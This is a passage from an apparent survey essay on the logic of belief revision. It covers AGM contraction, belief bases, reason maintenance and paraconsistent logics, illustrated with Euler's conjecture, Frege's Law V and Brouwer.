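Suppose this happens to Clara before she hears of the counterexample. She believes E and also Euler's full conjecture, G, which covers sixth powers, seventh powers and so on. The model leaves out the axioms of arithmetic for now, so that her belief set is consistent. She learns that Euler had no proof and stops believing E. Since G implies E, she must give up G too. But Recovery requires her to keep "if E then G", which means that if Euler was right about fifth powers, he was right about all the others. She had no evidence for that. If a mathematician she trusts later tells her, wrongly, that somebody has proved E, she must immediately believe G again, even though the reported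 proof covers only fifth powers.

Dropping Recovery while keeping belief sets is surprisingly hard. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a weaker-looking postulate, Core-retainment, which allows the agent to remove q only if q contributes in some way to the fact that K implies p. For belief sets, however, Core-retainment entails Recovery. Rott and Maurice Pagnucco studied severe withdrawal, an operation that avoids Recovery but makes the loss of one belief depend on the loss of another, unrelated one. Suppose a scholar believes that her car is outside and that Shakespeare wrote *The Tempest*. Under severe withdrawal, either she loses the second belief when she gives up the first, or she loses the first when she gives up the second. The encyclopedia still lists finding a plausible contraction without Recovery as an open problem for belief sets.

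### Belief bases

A belief base is a list of the sentences an agent explicitly holds. It doesn't have to contain their consequences, and different bases can have the same consequences. Clara's base might contain E and R, and Ben's might contain "91 is prime" and "it is dry". If Cn includes arithmetic, both bases imply everything, but only Clara's contains R.

Rott's first observation depends on closure, so it doesn't apply to bases. If Clara's base is {R, L} and she sees that it is dry, {¬R, L} is a smaller change than {¬R}. Both drop R and add ¬R, but {¬R} also drops L.

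*Partial meet pseudo-contractions* (David Santos, Bitencourt Matos and colleagues, 2018) describes the two standard ways of contracting a base B, both of which Sven Ove Hansson developed in the 1990s. One of them, partial meet contraction, works as it does for belief sets, except that the remainders, B ⊥ p, are subsets of the list B.

Kernel contraction instead starts from the p-kernels, which are the subsets of B that imply p and have no smaller subset that does. An incision function, σ, picks at least one sentence from every non-empty p-kernel, and the agent deletes whatever σ picks. What remains cannot imply p, because every argument for p has lost a premise.

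The two methods mostly agree, but kernel contraction can remove beliefs unnecessarily. Suppose Clara's base is {R, R or L, R ↔ L} and she wants to stop believing "R and L". Kernel contraction can leave her with R alone, even though R implies "R or L" and she had no reason to drop "R or L". Partial meet contraction can't produce this result.

In this example, Clara's base is {E, R, E → W, W → V, D, D → V}, where W is "searching for four such powers would waste time", D is "my computer is broken", and V is "I will do something else this evening". W and V aren't in the base, but she can infer both.

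Her friend shows her C. E implies ¬C by logic alone, so the only ¬C-kernel is {E}. She deletes E and adds C.

| Sentence | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| E | stated | gone |
| R | stated | stated |
| E → W | stated | stated |
| W → V | stated | stated |
| D | stated | stated |
| D → V | stated | stated |
| C | absent | stated |
| W | follows from E | no longer follows |
| V | follows from W, and from D | follows from D |

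Clara ought to make this change. Her belief about the rain stays because it was on her list, not because a selection function happened to pick it. W goes because it depended on E, and V stays because it had other support. Recovery also fails, as it should. If a base contains G and Clara gives up E, she has to delete G, and adding E later does not restore it.

When a belief rests on several premises, Clara can choose which one to give up. Suppose that, before she hears of C, somebody offers a prize for finding four such powers, and she wants to give up W. The only W-kernel is {E, E → W}. She can delete E → W if she decides that the prize makes the search worthwhile even if it is sure to fail, or delete E if she takes the prize as a sign that E is doubtful. Neither the base nor AGM determines which one she deletes.

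### The trouble with classical implication

The six-sentence base left out arithmetic, so we now add A, the conjunction of the axioms Clara accepts. A contradicts E, although she hasn't noticed. She can still revise correctly by C, because {E} alone implies ¬C and is therefore still the only kernel.

But suppose she looks out of the window and sees that it is dry. She now has to contract by R. One R-kernel is {R}. Another is {A, E}, because A and E contradict each other and so together classically imply everything, including that it is raining, while neither implies this alone. She must delete something from each kernel, so seeing that it is dry forces her to give up either Euler's conjecture or arithmetic. Learning from her friend that 2 + 2 = 4 would have forced the same choice.

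Withdrawing a true theorem is no easier with a belief base than with a belief set. Let Z be a set of axioms strong enough for the mathematics of maps, written as one sentence, and let F be the four-colour theorem. A mathematician in 1890 has the base {Z, F, R} and has just learned that Kempe's proof fails. F has two kernels, {F} and {Z}, so he can't withdraw the theorem without also withdrawing the axioms.

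Neither kind of contraction can remove a logical truth. Suppose Clara's list includes "either Goldbach's conjecture is true or it is not", where Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number above 2 is a sum of two primes. She then reads Brouwer and begins to doubt that the sentence has to be true. She could cross it out with a pencil, but the empty set implies it, so partial meet contraction returns the base unchanged, as it does a belief set. Kernel contraction also leaves the base unchanged, because the sentence's only kernel is the empty set, which contains nothing for the incision function to remove.

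All three failures come from the test for "implies". Replacing the belief set with a list makes the agent's stated beliefs finite and specific, but contraction still depends on every classical consequence of the list, including those nobody has worked out.

### Limiting what counts as relevant

In her thesis, *Resource Bounded Belief Revision* (2000), Renata Wassermann set out to build a theory for agents with limited time, memory and reasoning ability. She starts from informal work by the philosophers Gilbert Harman and Christopher Cherniak, and wants the theory to separate explicit from implicit beliefs and still work when beliefs are inconsistent. She distinguishes an agent's explicit beliefs from its active ones, which are those in use at the moment. An active belief can also be provisional. In these terms, C is active and provisional while Clara does the multiplication, and she accepts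 it when the two sides match. *Resource bounded belief revision* (2001), a journal article drawn from the thesis, explains that the agent reasons by single steps of inference and that AGM's ideal reasoner is a limiting case.

One way to limit reasoning is to limit its premises. Wassermann and Hansson (1999), in *Local Change*, define a local consequence operator that uses only the relevant part of a base. Roughly, if c(p, B) is the part of B relevant to p, the agent checks whether p is in Cn(c(p, B)). When Clara sees that it is dry, the relevant part contains R and perhaps other beliefs about the weather, but not A or E. The contradiction between A and E therefore doesn't affect the revision, and she keeps both.

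Wassermann (2000), in *Local Diagnosis*, gives an algorithm for finding the relevant part of a list of beliefs and applies it to finding faults in a circuit. A graph records which facts bear directly on which others. The search starts from the facts mentioned in the new observation and follows the links outwards until it reaches the end of every path or runs out of time or memory. After a faulty reading in a circuit of 11 components, it picked out three to examine. Two were the real suspects, and the third was irrelevant.

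Mathematics has no equivalent of a circuit's wiring diagram to show which beliefs are relevant to each other. When Clara's friend mentions that 2 + 2 = 4, the relevant part of her base surely includes A. Whether it also includes E depends on how closely the modeller links addition to fifth powers, and if E is included, the contradiction returns. Local change also doesn't help with Goldbach's conjecture. Even if the part of the base relevant to "either it is true or it is not" is empty, its classical consequences include every tautology.

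### Limiting the inferences themselves

The more thorough repair is to replace Cn with something weaker. Hansson and Wassermann showed that partial meet contraction on a base doesn't need classical logic, only monotony (extra premises never cancel a consequence) and compactness (whatever follows from a set of sentences follows from some finite part of it). Souza states their representation theorem in *Contração Seletiva*: for any compact logic, an operation on B is a partial meet contraction if and only if it meets Success (the contracted base must not imply p, unless p is in Cn(∅)), Inclusion and two new conditions.

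- **Uniformity:** if exactly the same subsets of B imply p and q, then B ÷ p = B ÷ q.
- **Relevance:** if the agent drops q, some set between B ÷ p and B doesn't imply p but would do so with q added.

Relevance takes over the work of Recovery. It allows the agent to drop a sentence only if that sentence helps to imply p.

An operator that suits Clara uses a fixed set of simple rules, such as modus ponens (from p and "if p then q", infer q), one multiplication or addition using A, and recognising an exception to a general claim. Each rule needs at least one premise, and none lets her infer every statement from a contradiction. Let C₁₀(B) contain whatever can be reached from B in at most ten steps. C₁₀ is monotonic and compact, and C₁₀(∅) is empty.

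Computing 27⁵ takes four multiplications. Computing all five powers takes twenty, and the sum takes three additions, so C doesn't follow from A within ten steps. Clara can therefore hold A and E without a contradiction following in that many steps. Once she has done the sum and added C to her list, a contradiction with E is one step away. Z doesn't yield F, the theorem about maps, within ten steps either, so the mathematician of 1890 can delete F and keep Z. Clara can also delete the sentence about Goldbach's conjecture, because nothing else on her list leads to it.

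The ten-step limit is arbitrary, and someone who accepts the tenth step of an argument but not the eleventh isn't obviously competent. The operator also breaks the rule Cn(Cn(A)) = Cn(A), since ten more steps may yield something new. Souza points out that without this rule partial meet contraction loses a guarantee called relative closure. It may then delete a stated sentence that the remaining ones still imply, which is the kind of unnecessary loss it was supposed to avoid.

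Marlo Souza and Wassermann keep both a strong and a weak operator. Souza and Wassermann (2021), in *Belief Contraction in Non-classical logics as Hyperintensional Belief Change*, argue that changes of belief in several restricted logics used in computer science fit one hyperintensional framework. They continued the project with Souza and Wassermann (2022), in *Hyperintensional Partial Meet Contractions*. As Souza reports the definitions, a hyperintensional logic has two consequence operators on the same language, Cn and C, with C(X) ⊆ Cn(X) for every set X. The weaker operator, C, can separate sentences that Cn treats as equivalent. The new remainders are

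B ⊥ᶜ p = {B′ ⊆ B : p ∉ C(B′), and B″ ⊆ B′ for some B″ ∈ B ⊥ p}

and the contraction is ⋂ γ(B ⊥ᶜ p). An acceptable set must include at least one ordinary remainder, which the agent could have kept under the strong logic. It can then keep more, as long as the weak logic doesn't lead back to p.

The four-colour theorem shows the benefit. Let Cn be classical consequence, and let C be too weak to derive F from Z. The base is {Z, F, R}, and its only ordinary remainder for F is {R}. The new remainders are {R} and {R, Z}. If γ selects {R, Z}, the mathematician gives up the theorem and keeps the axioms. The definition also allows γ to select {R}, so it permits the sensible answer but doesn't require it.

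The definition is less useful for revising logic. If p is a theorem of Cn, p has no ordinary remainders, so a hyperintensional remainder has nothing to include, and p stays. Clara still can't cross out her sentence about Goldbach's conjecture unless the modeller also weakens Cn. Souza's own operation avoids this problem by replacing remainders with impossible worlds, which are ways things could not be. He proves that it covers every hyperintensional partial meet contraction that respects relative closure under C, but the result does not establish the converse.

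### Recording reasons

A base cannot record that one stated belief depends on another. If Clara had inferred W from E and written it on her list, W would still be there after E was removed. Aravanis (2023), in *Deductive belief change*, credits Hansson with drawing attention to beliefs that people state but hold only because of others, and introduces a new operation to deal with them. Computer scientists had addressed the problem much earlier by storing the reasons for beliefs.

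Jon Doyle published a truth maintenance system in 1979. He later preferred the name "reason maintenance" because the program doesn't check whether anything is true. *Reason Maintenance and Belief Revision* (Doyle 1992) describes the system in terms of nodes, which stand for beliefs or other data, and reasons, which have the form (I, O, c). If every node in I is believed and no node in O is, c must be believed too. A node is "in" if it is believed and "out" otherwise. A state is legal if it obeys all the reasons and every node that is in has a non-circular argument behind it, so two beliefs that support only each other must both be out.

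Clara's reasons could look like this, where Q is "Euler thought that E was true" and X is "there is a known exception to E":

- ({}, {}, Q), ({}, {}, R) and ({}, {}, D): she holds these without further support.
- ({Q}, {X}, E): she trusts Euler unless there is a known exception.
- ({E}, {}, W), ({W}, {}, V) and ({D}, {}, V): these are the inferences she has drawn.

After checking the sum, she adds ({}, {}, C) and ({C}, {}, X). X comes in, so her reason for E no longer applies and E goes out. W then goes out too. V stays in because of D, and R is unaffected. If W had been in an ordinary belief base, she would have had to remember to remove it.

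The history of the four-colour theorem is also easy to represent. From 1879 the node for F is in, with Kempe's proof as its reason. In 1890 that reason fails and F goes out, while the axioms stay in. In 1976 F comes back in with a new reason. The program doesn't check whether the axioms imply F, because it imposes no logic on its nodes. For the same reason, it can withdraw a tautology or contain a contradiction without accepting every statement.

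A second program handles contradictions once the user has specified which nodes count as contradictory. It traces the arguments back to an assumption, meaning a belief whose reason has something in O, and defeats it. If Clara had entered E as a premise, with no exceptions allowed, the program would have found nothing to defeat and left her believing both E and C.

Harman and Gärdenfors objected that people rarely remember why they believe things. This is a fair objection to the system as psychology, but it has less force against a standard for revision, because if Clara has forgotten that W came from E and goes on believing W, she has made a mistake. Gärdenfors also thought that storing reasons took too many resources. Doyle replied that an entrenchment ordering detailed enough to replace those reasons would take at least as many to update. Alechina, Jago and Logan later showed, in *Resource-bounded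 belief revision and contraction*, that contraction for a resource-bounded reasoner can satisfy all of AGM's basic postulates for contraction except Recovery, and can run in linear time, so that twice as much data takes about twice as long.

A more serious weakness is that the program draws only the inferences that someone has supplied. If nobody adds ({C}, {}, X), Clara believes both C and E, just as she did when they were unconnected atoms. A record of reasons shows which conclusions she must give up when a premise fails, but not which conclusions she should have drawn.

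### Dependence on wording

A drawback of lists is that the result of a revision depends on how the beliefs are written. If Clara's base is {E, R}, she can give up E and keep R, but if she wrote the same beliefs as the single sentence "E and R", giving up E means deleting that sentence and losing R too. David Santos and colleagues give a similar example about Cleopatra, in which someone who has written down "she had a son and a daughter" can't give up the belief about the son and keep the one about the daughter.

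They trace the problem to Inclusion. A contracted base may contain only sentences from the old one, so the agent can delete a sentence but can't weaken it. In an example of Hansson's, someone believes, for independent reasons, that Andy is the mayor's son and that Bob is too. She then hears the mayor mention "my only son". She ought to keep the belief that one of them is his son, but that sentence wasn't on her list. Hansson proposed a weaker condition, Cn(B ÷ p) ⊆ Cn(B), which lets the agent add new sentences as long as they follow from the old ones. Operations that satisfy both this condition and Success are called pseudo-contractions. The modeller chooses which consequences to add. Splitting "E and R" into its two parts before contracting is enough to save Clara's belief about the rain, while adding every classical consequence turns the base into a belief set and brings back all the earlier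 problems.

David Santos and colleagues also allow that wording sometimes carries information. Two claims that somebody entered together may have come from one source, and if the source is bad, both should go. Mathematics needs some sensitivity to wording, which AGM lacked. Clara should react differently to C and "2 + 2 = 4", even though they are necessarily equivalent. But she should react in the same way to "E and R" and "R and E", which are also equivalent. In a list, each pair is just two different sentences, so the inference rules have to distinguish the cases. They can make swapping the halves of a conjunction a single step and put a search for four fifth powers far out of reach.

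## Weaker logics, and giving up an axiom or a law of logic

Limits on inference protect people from contradictions they haven't found yet, but help less once they find one. Frege faced this problem in June 1902, when Russell wrote to him that his account of arithmetic was inconsistent.

Frege's Basic Law V implies that every condition has a class, made up of exactly the things that meet it. Russell chose the condition of being a class that is not a member of itself. Let S be the sentence "the class for this condition is a member of itself". If S is true, the class does not meet the condition, so it is not a member of itself. If S is false, the class meets the condition, so it is a member of itself. S and ¬S therefore both follow.

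Frege replied six days after the date on Russell's letter. He accepted the argument, wrote that Law V appeared to be false, and looked for a replacement. He knew that in his logic a contradiction implies every sentence, yet he never concluded that 2 + 2 = 5. Law V was also a sensible axiom to give up, because he had written in 1893 that it was the only one he expected anyone to dispute. In AGM's terms, it was the least entrenched.

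AGM can't describe this change, because Frege's belief set was already the absurd one before the letter arrived. In 1903 he published a weaker version of Law V, but logicians later proved that it contradicts the existence of two different objects. Arithmetic needs more than one number, so in AGM Frege's new belief set is also the absurd one.

A paraconsistent logic is one without explosion, the principle that a contradiction implies everything. If Frege replaced classical logic with a paraconsistent one, he could believe S and ¬S without believing that 2 + 2 = 5.

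### Four truth values

A classical sentence is either true or false. In first-degree entailment (FDE), a sentence can also be both or neither. Wassermann (2010), in *On AGM for Non-Classical Logics*, sets out the rules, which sound just like the classical ones:

- ¬p is true if p is false, and false if p is true.
- "p and q" is true if both parts are true, and false if at least one part is false.
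- "p or q" is true if at least one part is true, and false if both parts are false.

A sentence is at least true if it is either true only or both true and false. A conclusion follows from some premises if it is at least true in every case where all the premises are. In the table, P is "Paris is in Peru", which is false only.

| S | ¬S | S or P | S or ¬S |
|---|---|---|---|
| true only | false only | true only | true only |
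| false only | true only | false only | true only |
| both | both | both | both |
| neither | neither | neither | neither |

The classical argument from S and ¬S to P first derives "S or P" from S, then derives P from "S or P" and ¬S. The second step, called disjunctive syllogism, fails when S is both true and false and P is only false, because S, ¬S and "S or P" are then all at least true.

The "neither" row means that FDE has no tautologies, because if every atomic sentence is neither true nor false, so is every sentence built from them. Cn(∅) is therefore empty, and the Success postulate requires contraction to be able to remove any sentence, so Clara can now give up "either Goldbach's conjecture is true or it is not".

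She can't give up FDE's entailments, however. If she believes Goldbach's conjecture, she must also believe that it is either true or not, because p implies "p or ¬p". FDE also treats ¬¬p as equivalent to p, so a belief set closed under FDE can't contain ¬¬(p or ¬p) without also containing "p or ¬p". This makes FDE unsuitable for Brouwer, who rejected "p or ¬p" as a general law but accepted ¬¬(p or ¬p), because he agreed that nobody could ever refute an instance of the law.

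Graham Priest's logic of paradox (LP) allows "both" but not "neither", which makes every classical tautology a theorem again. Changing each atomic sentence that is both true and false to true only turns any LP case into a classical case, where every classical tautology is true. Restoring the value "both" can make a tautology false as well, but can't stop it from being true. So in LP, Clara can believe a contradiction but can't withdraw her sentence about Goldbach's conjecture. Someone who believes S and ¬S in LP must also believe ¬(S and ¬S).

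Both logics have a serious drawback. Classical logic treats "if p then q" as "¬p or q", which makes modus ponens a form of disjunctive syllogism. Girard and Tanaka (2016) point out in *Paraconsistent Dynamics* that modus ponens fails in LP. If Clara believes E and "if E then W", where W is "searching for four such powers would waste time", she can no longer infer W, as any logically competent agent would.

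To remedy this, Priest considers only the cases with as few contradictions as the premises allow. Modus ponens then works wherever no contradiction interferes with it. But a new premise may introduce a contradiction and cancel an earlier conclusion, which breaks one of the three conditions on Cn. Girard and Tanaka add a separate conditional to LP that has its own truth table and always satisfies modus ponens.

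### Clara's arithmetic in a weaker logic

Suppose Clara's belief set contains everything that follows in LP from A (her axioms of arithmetic), E and R. In classical logic this would be the absurd belief set, but a strange model of arithmetic shows that it isn't in LP.

Priest has studied models that merge all the whole numbers from some point upwards into a single number that is both equal and unequal to itself. In one such model, the merging starts at 1,000. Every truth about the ordinary numbers is still at least true in this model. E is at least true too, because it has no exceptions below 1,000, and above that point any two equal totals are also unequal. But "7 is even" and "2 + 2 = 5" are false only, so neither follows from A and E in LP. Neither follows in FDE either, because FDE allows all of LP's cases and more. "It is dry" and "Paris is in Peru" don't follow in either logic, so Clara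 and Ben no longer have the same beliefs.

Revision also improves. E implies ¬C, so ¬C is in Clara's belief set. To revise by C, she must first withdraw ¬C, which means giving up E too, but she can keep A and R. If her friend tells her instead that 2 + 2 = 4, her beliefs don't change, because 2 + 2 ≠ 4 was never among them. When arithmetic was part of Cn, AGM revision gave the same result for both pieces of information.

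The account is weak on what Clara believes before her friend says anything. She can derive C from A by applying the general equations to particular numbers and replacing equals with equals, and the usual quantified versions of LP and FDE allow both steps. C refutes E, so on this account she already believed E, ¬E, C and ¬C. She therefore learns nothing new from her friend's sum, and only drops half of a contradiction that she didn't know she had.

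The first of AGM's trivial results also holds here. If a theorem follows from someone's axioms in the weaker logic, learning it changes nothing. Some theorems may no longer follow, because their proofs rely on modus ponens. The mathematician of 1890 might then be able to doubt the four-colour theorem and keep his axioms, but many theorems that he could prove in two lines would no longer follow from those axioms, for the same reason.

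### Why remove anything?

If contradictions are harmless, it isn't obvious why a reviser should ever give anything up. *AGM-Like Paraconsistent Belief Change* (Testa, Coniglio and Ribeiro, 2017) quotes Priest's question about new information: "Why not simply add the belief to our belief-set"? On that view, Frege could have accepted Russell's contradiction as a new theorem without giving up an axiom.

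Priest didn't think people should accept every contradiction. It is sometimes reasonable to accept one for a while. Girard and Tanaka's example is Niels Bohr's theory of the atom, which combined classical and quantum principles that contradicted each other. Physicists were not irrational to use it. But when good evidence favours one side, it is a mistake to keep believing both, so if Clara has checked the sum, she should stop believing E.

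This result is hard to get from Grove's spheres. Restall and Slaney (1995), in *Realistic Belief Revision*, worked out a version of AGM for belief sets closed under FDE. They replaced Grove's possible worlds with prime theories, which are sets of sentences that contain all their consequences and contain "p or q" only if they contain p or q. A prime theory can contain both p and ¬p, or neither. Suppose Clara believes E and learns C. Under Grove's rule, she moves outwards only if the innermost sphere has no prime theory containing C. If that sphere has every prime theory compatible with her beliefs, some of them contain both E and C. So she stays in that sphere, adds C, and keeps E. Koji Tanaka proved in 2005 that in most paraconsistent logics revision by spheres is the same as expansion.

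The Levi identity avoids this by requiring Clara to contract by ¬C before she adds C. Wassermann reports that Restall and Slaney kept AGM's contraction postulates except for Recovery. Without disjunctive syllogism, the earlier trouble with Recovery disappears. If Clara gives up E and Euler's full conjecture G but keeps "¬E or G", a false report that somebody has proved E won't bring G back.

Restall and Slaney also describe how to remove contradictions gradually. The agent chooses a vocabulary, makes the beliefs expressed in it consistent, and treats them as the most entrenched. Frege, for example, could have started with sentences about particular sums and left the theory of classes for later. Working mathematicians did roughly this while logicians argued about sets.

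In Edwin Mares's 2002 theory, which Wassermann summarises, a belief state consists of a set of accepted sentences and a set of rejected ones. The agent may accept both p and ¬p, but is coherent only if no sentence is in both sets. Frege could then accept S and ¬S and still reject "2 + 2 = 5". An agent who rejects a sentence must also reject any sentence that implies it. Since G implies E, Clara must reject G if she rejects E.

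Rejecting E is stronger than accepting ¬E, because a paraconsistent agent can accept ¬E and still believe E. This answers Priest's question about why anyone would remove a belief, provided that something makes the agent reject it. Mares describes how to revise by a new rejection, but Clara receives C as something to accept, so her reason for rejecting E has to come from elsewhere.

Girard and Tanaka start from a plausibility order instead of a belief set. What an agent believes depends only on the most plausible worlds, which needn't include every contradictory world compatible with those beliefs. Their "radical" revision by p deletes all the worlds where p is only false. Their "moderate" revision keeps those worlds but makes them less plausible than all the others. In one of their examples, an agent who believes ¬q revises by p and ends up believing q instead, because q is true in all the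 p-worlds. Adding p to the agent's beliefs could not have removed ¬q, so this is a real revision. But both operations keep worlds where p is both true and false. Whether Clara gives up E when she learns C therefore depends on whether she finds the contradictory C-worlds less plausible than the rest, and the logic doesn't require her to.

Schwind, Konieczny and Pino Pérez argue in *On Paraconsistent Belief Revision in LP* (2022) that joining new information to old in LP doesn't amount to a change of belief. They adapt the standard postulates to agents whose beliefs are partly inconsistent. *Paraconsistent belief revision* (2024) presents an LP revision operator that satisfies a generalised version of the AGM postulates.

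### Marking claims as consistent

Another family, the logics of formal inconsistency, lets the agent decide where explosion applies. These logics have an extra symbol, ∘, where ∘p means that p is consistent. Together, p and ¬p imply everything only if the agent also accepts ∘p. Testa and colleagues call this "gentle explosion" and use it to build AGM∘, a version of AGM.

The symbol gives an agent more possible attitudes. In AGM, she can accept p, reject it (by accepting ¬p) or do neither. In AGM∘, she can also do both, or mark p as consistent. She "boldly accepts" p if she accepts it and marks it as consistent, and "boldly rejects" p if she rejects it and marks it as consistent. Testa and colleagues illustrate all seven attitudes with belief in Poseidon. For example, a person who boldly believes in Poseidon can't accept that he doesn't exist, even for the sake of argument.

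Contraction changes to match. Success now applies to p only if p is not a theorem and the agent doesn't accept ∘p. A new postulate, Failure, covers the remaining case:

If ∘p ∈ K, then K ÷ p = K.

So marking a claim as consistent protects it from withdrawal. This is reasonable for Clara's multiplication tables but risky for E. If she marked E as consistent, she couldn't withdraw it, and accepting ¬E would give her the absurd belief set. She could avoid this by withdrawing ∘E first. But in some of these logics ∘∘p is a theorem for every p, so Failure applies to ∘E too and she can never remove the mark.

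AGM∘ also lets a belief set pass through a contradiction. Hansson had proposed reversing the two steps of the Levi identity for belief bases, and Testa and colleagues extend this to belief sets:

K ⊛ p = (K + p) ÷ ¬p

In a paraconsistent logic, adding p to a belief set that contains ¬p needn't produce the absurd belief set, so the agent can hold both claims, compare them, and then give one up. Testa (2015) argues in *The Cost of Consistency* that preserving information conflicts with maintaining consistency, and that paraconsistent revision reduces this conflict. An agent who doesn't have to remove ¬p in advance may find that she can keep it.

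AGM∘ can't describe Frege during the week in June 1902 when he had Russell's proof and had not yet decided what to give up, although the reverse order seems to fit his situation. Its logic includes a conditional that obeys modus ponens, and with it one can define a second negation, ∼, for which ordinary explosion holds. Law V covers every condition the language can express, so it gives a class of all classes that are not members of themselves in the sense of ∼. Russell's argument then leads to the absurd belief set. A modeller could restrict Law V to conditions that use only the weaker negation, but Frege believed the unrestricted law. FDE doesn't have this problem, because nobody can define an explosive negation in it.

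AGM∘ treats equivalent sentences more carefully than AGM. In these logics, two sentences can be equivalent without their negations being equivalent. If arithmetic is part of Cn, C is equivalent to "2 + 2 = 4", but ¬C needn't be equivalent to "2 + 2 ≠ 4". Testa and colleagues' version of Extensionality therefore requires equivalent sentences to have the same effect only if their negations are also equivalent. In 2024 logicians extended the system with a stronger logic, RCbr, in which equivalent sentences can replace each other even inside a negation, and used it to define contraction by entrenchment. This is an improvement for ordinary beliefs, but if arithmetic counts as part of the logic, it makes C and "2 + 2 = 4" interchangeable again.

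| Logic | Do p and ¬p imply everything? | Can an agent withdraw "p or ¬p"? | Do "p or q" and ¬p imply q? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | Yes | No | Yes |
| FDE | No | Yes, with any beliefs that imply it | No |
| LP | No | No | No |
| AGM∘ | Only with ∘p | No | Only with ∘p |

### Changing the logic itself

In all these theories the agent's beliefs change and the logic stays the same, whereas Brouwer changed his logic. Newton da Costa and Otávio Bueno allow for a change of logic, according to Wassermann. They use a series of paraconsistent logics, each weaker than the one before. In the first, p and ¬p imply everything if the agent also accepts ¬(p and ¬p). An agent whose beliefs have become absurd can either give some of them up or move to a weaker logic in the series. Da Costa and Bueno don't say how to choose. Frege, who faced this choice, kept his logic and changed Law V, but some later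 logicians have kept the principle that every condition has a class and changed the logic.

W. V. Quine gave the best-known argument that logic is open to revision. In "Two Dogmas of Empiricism" (1951), he compared our beliefs to a web that touches experience only at its edges. When experience conflicts with the web, we can make changes in many places, and no statement is safe from revision. His example was a proposal to simplify quantum mechanics by giving up the law that every claim is either true or false. Logic is near the centre of the web, so changing it disturbs almost everything else. Quine thought this was a good reason to revise logic last.

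Quine later raised a difficulty for his own view in *Philosophy of Logic* (1970). He considered someone who accepts a sentence of the form "p and not p" but denies that it implies everything, and he doubted that this person still means negation by "not". "When he tries to deny the doctrine," Quine wrote, "he only changes the subject." If Quine is right, Priest and a classical logician don't disagree about contradictions, because they mean different things by "not".

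A supporter of FDE can reasonably reply that FDE uses the classical rule for "not", which makes ¬p true if p is false and false if p is true. The FDE supporter and the classical logician disagree about whether a sentence can be true and false at once, and that looks like a disagreement about sentences rather than about the word "not". Quine could answer that the meaning of "not" includes the inferences people make with it. But even if Brouwer changed the meaning of his words, he also stopped accepting proofs he had accepted before, and a theory of revision should be able to describe that.

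Priest treats the choice of a logic like the choice of a scientific theory. List the qualities that make a theory good, such as fit with the evidence, simplicity, strength and consistency. In logic, the evidence includes our judgements about whether particular arguments are valid. Give each theory T a score μᵢ(T) for each quality and each quality a weight wᵢ. The overall value of T is then

ρ(T) = w₁μ₁(T) + … + wₙμₙ(T)

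Suppose Frege considers only simplicity and consistency, each scored out of ten (the scores here are invented). Keeping classical logic and restricting Law V scores 4 for simplicity and 10 for consistency. Keeping Law V and weakening the logic scores 8 for simplicity and 2 for consistency. The first option wins by 14 to 10 if the two qualities count equally, but the second wins by 26 to 22 if simplicity counts three times as much.

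Priest proposed this in 2001 as a model of belief change in general, and Wassermann notes that it violates every AGM postulate for revision. Priest thought that it should, because he wanted to cover conceptual breakthroughs as well as small corrections. The Success postulate fails, for instance, because the best set of beliefs overall may leave out the new information. The model is flexible enough to describe Frege, Brouwer and Clara, but mainly because it leaves so much open. It doesn't determine the weights, or the score Clara should give to a belief set that contains both E and C. The agent also needs some logic to work out what each theory implies before she can score it. This circularity isn't fatal if the candidates all permit the reasoning she uses, but they may not.

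### Whether anyone can adopt a rule of inference

Saul Kripke attacked the idea of choosing a logic in lectures he gave in 1974. Romina Padró developed his argument in her doctoral thesis of 2015 and named it the adoption problem. Kripke imagined a man who has never noticed that a general statement implies its instances. The man believes that all ravens are black, but he draws no conclusion about any particular raven. We tell him the rule, "from any general statement, each of its instances follows", and he believes us. The argument is that this won't help him:

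1. To adopt a rule is to accept a statement of it and to start inferring in accordance with the rule because of that acceptance.
2. The statement of this rule is itself general. It covers all general statements and mentions no ravens.
3. To apply it to ravens, the man has to infer an instance from a general statement.
4. He can do that only if he already infers in accordance with the rule.
5. If he already does so, he has nothing to adopt. If he doesn't, accepting the statement will not get him started. So nobody can adopt this rule.

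Padró makes a similar argument about modus ponens. A person who learns the rule "if you accept p and 'if p then q', infer q" must use modus ponens to apply it. Lewis Carroll made much the same point in 1895, in a dialogue where a tortoise accepts every premise Achilles offers but never draws the conclusion.

The first premise is the easiest to question. Children and logic students learn ways of inferring through practice and correction, without deducing each step from a stated rule. Kripke's man might learn to make inferences about ravens in the same way. A defender of the argument can reply that Quine and Priest were describing a reasoned choice between theories, and that this kind of training is not such a choice. That seems right, but someone can still decide on reasoned grounds that a logic is better and then train herself to use it.

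The argument also applies only to gaining a few very basic rules. Brouwer instead stopped using a rule, and he could apply his new policy to particular proofs with modus ponens and universal instantiation, both of which he kept.

AGM has the structure that Kripke's argument describes. Revision changes K and never changes Cn, so a reviser can add a statement of a rule to K without starting to infer by it. But a reviser can adopt some laws by adding sentences to K. If someone who reasons in FDE adds "p or ¬p" for every atomic sentence p, she rules out the cases where a sentence is neither true nor false, and she then draws exactly the conclusions that LP allows.

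Testa and colleagues cite a theorem that a conclusion follows classically from some premises if and only if it follows in the basic logic of formal inconsistency from those premises plus ∘p for suitable sentences p. So someone who starts with the weaker logic can come to reason classically about whole numbers by believing that claims about them are consistent. She can go back by withdrawing those beliefs, unless she has made them permanent. Her change of logic is then an ordinary change of belief, although her basic logic never changes. Someone who reasons in LP can't do this, because no sentence of LP has the same effect as ∘p.

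### One language for several logics

Clara might want to consider several logics before settling on one. She might believe that a proof is valid by classical standards but not by Brouwer's, and be unsure which standards are right. An ordinary formal language can't express this, because its symbols have one fixed interpretation.

Kocurek's *The Logic of Hyperlogic Part B* develops a language for stating what holds according to different logics and which logic is correct. In most possible-worlds models, a sentence is true or false at a world. In hyperlogic, it is true or false at a world under an interpretation, which settles what "not", "or", "if" and "entails" mean. A term such as "classical logic" stands for a set of interpretations, and "According to classical logic, p" is true if p is true under every interpretation in that set. Used as a sentence, the term means that classical logic is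 correct. One can therefore state in this language that "p or ¬p" holds according to classical logic, that it fails according to Brouwer's logic, and that Brouwer's logic is correct.

Hyperlogic fixes very little in advance. AGM places three conditions on Cn: a sentence entails itself, extra premises don't cancel an entailment, and entailments can be chained. Hyperlogic has close counterparts of these conditions, but they are optional axioms. A modeller can even leave out the principle that whatever a truth entails is true. Kocurek proves that many combinations of such axioms capture exactly the intended class of models. But once the language can generalise over all propositions, no list of axioms and rules yields every valid inference.

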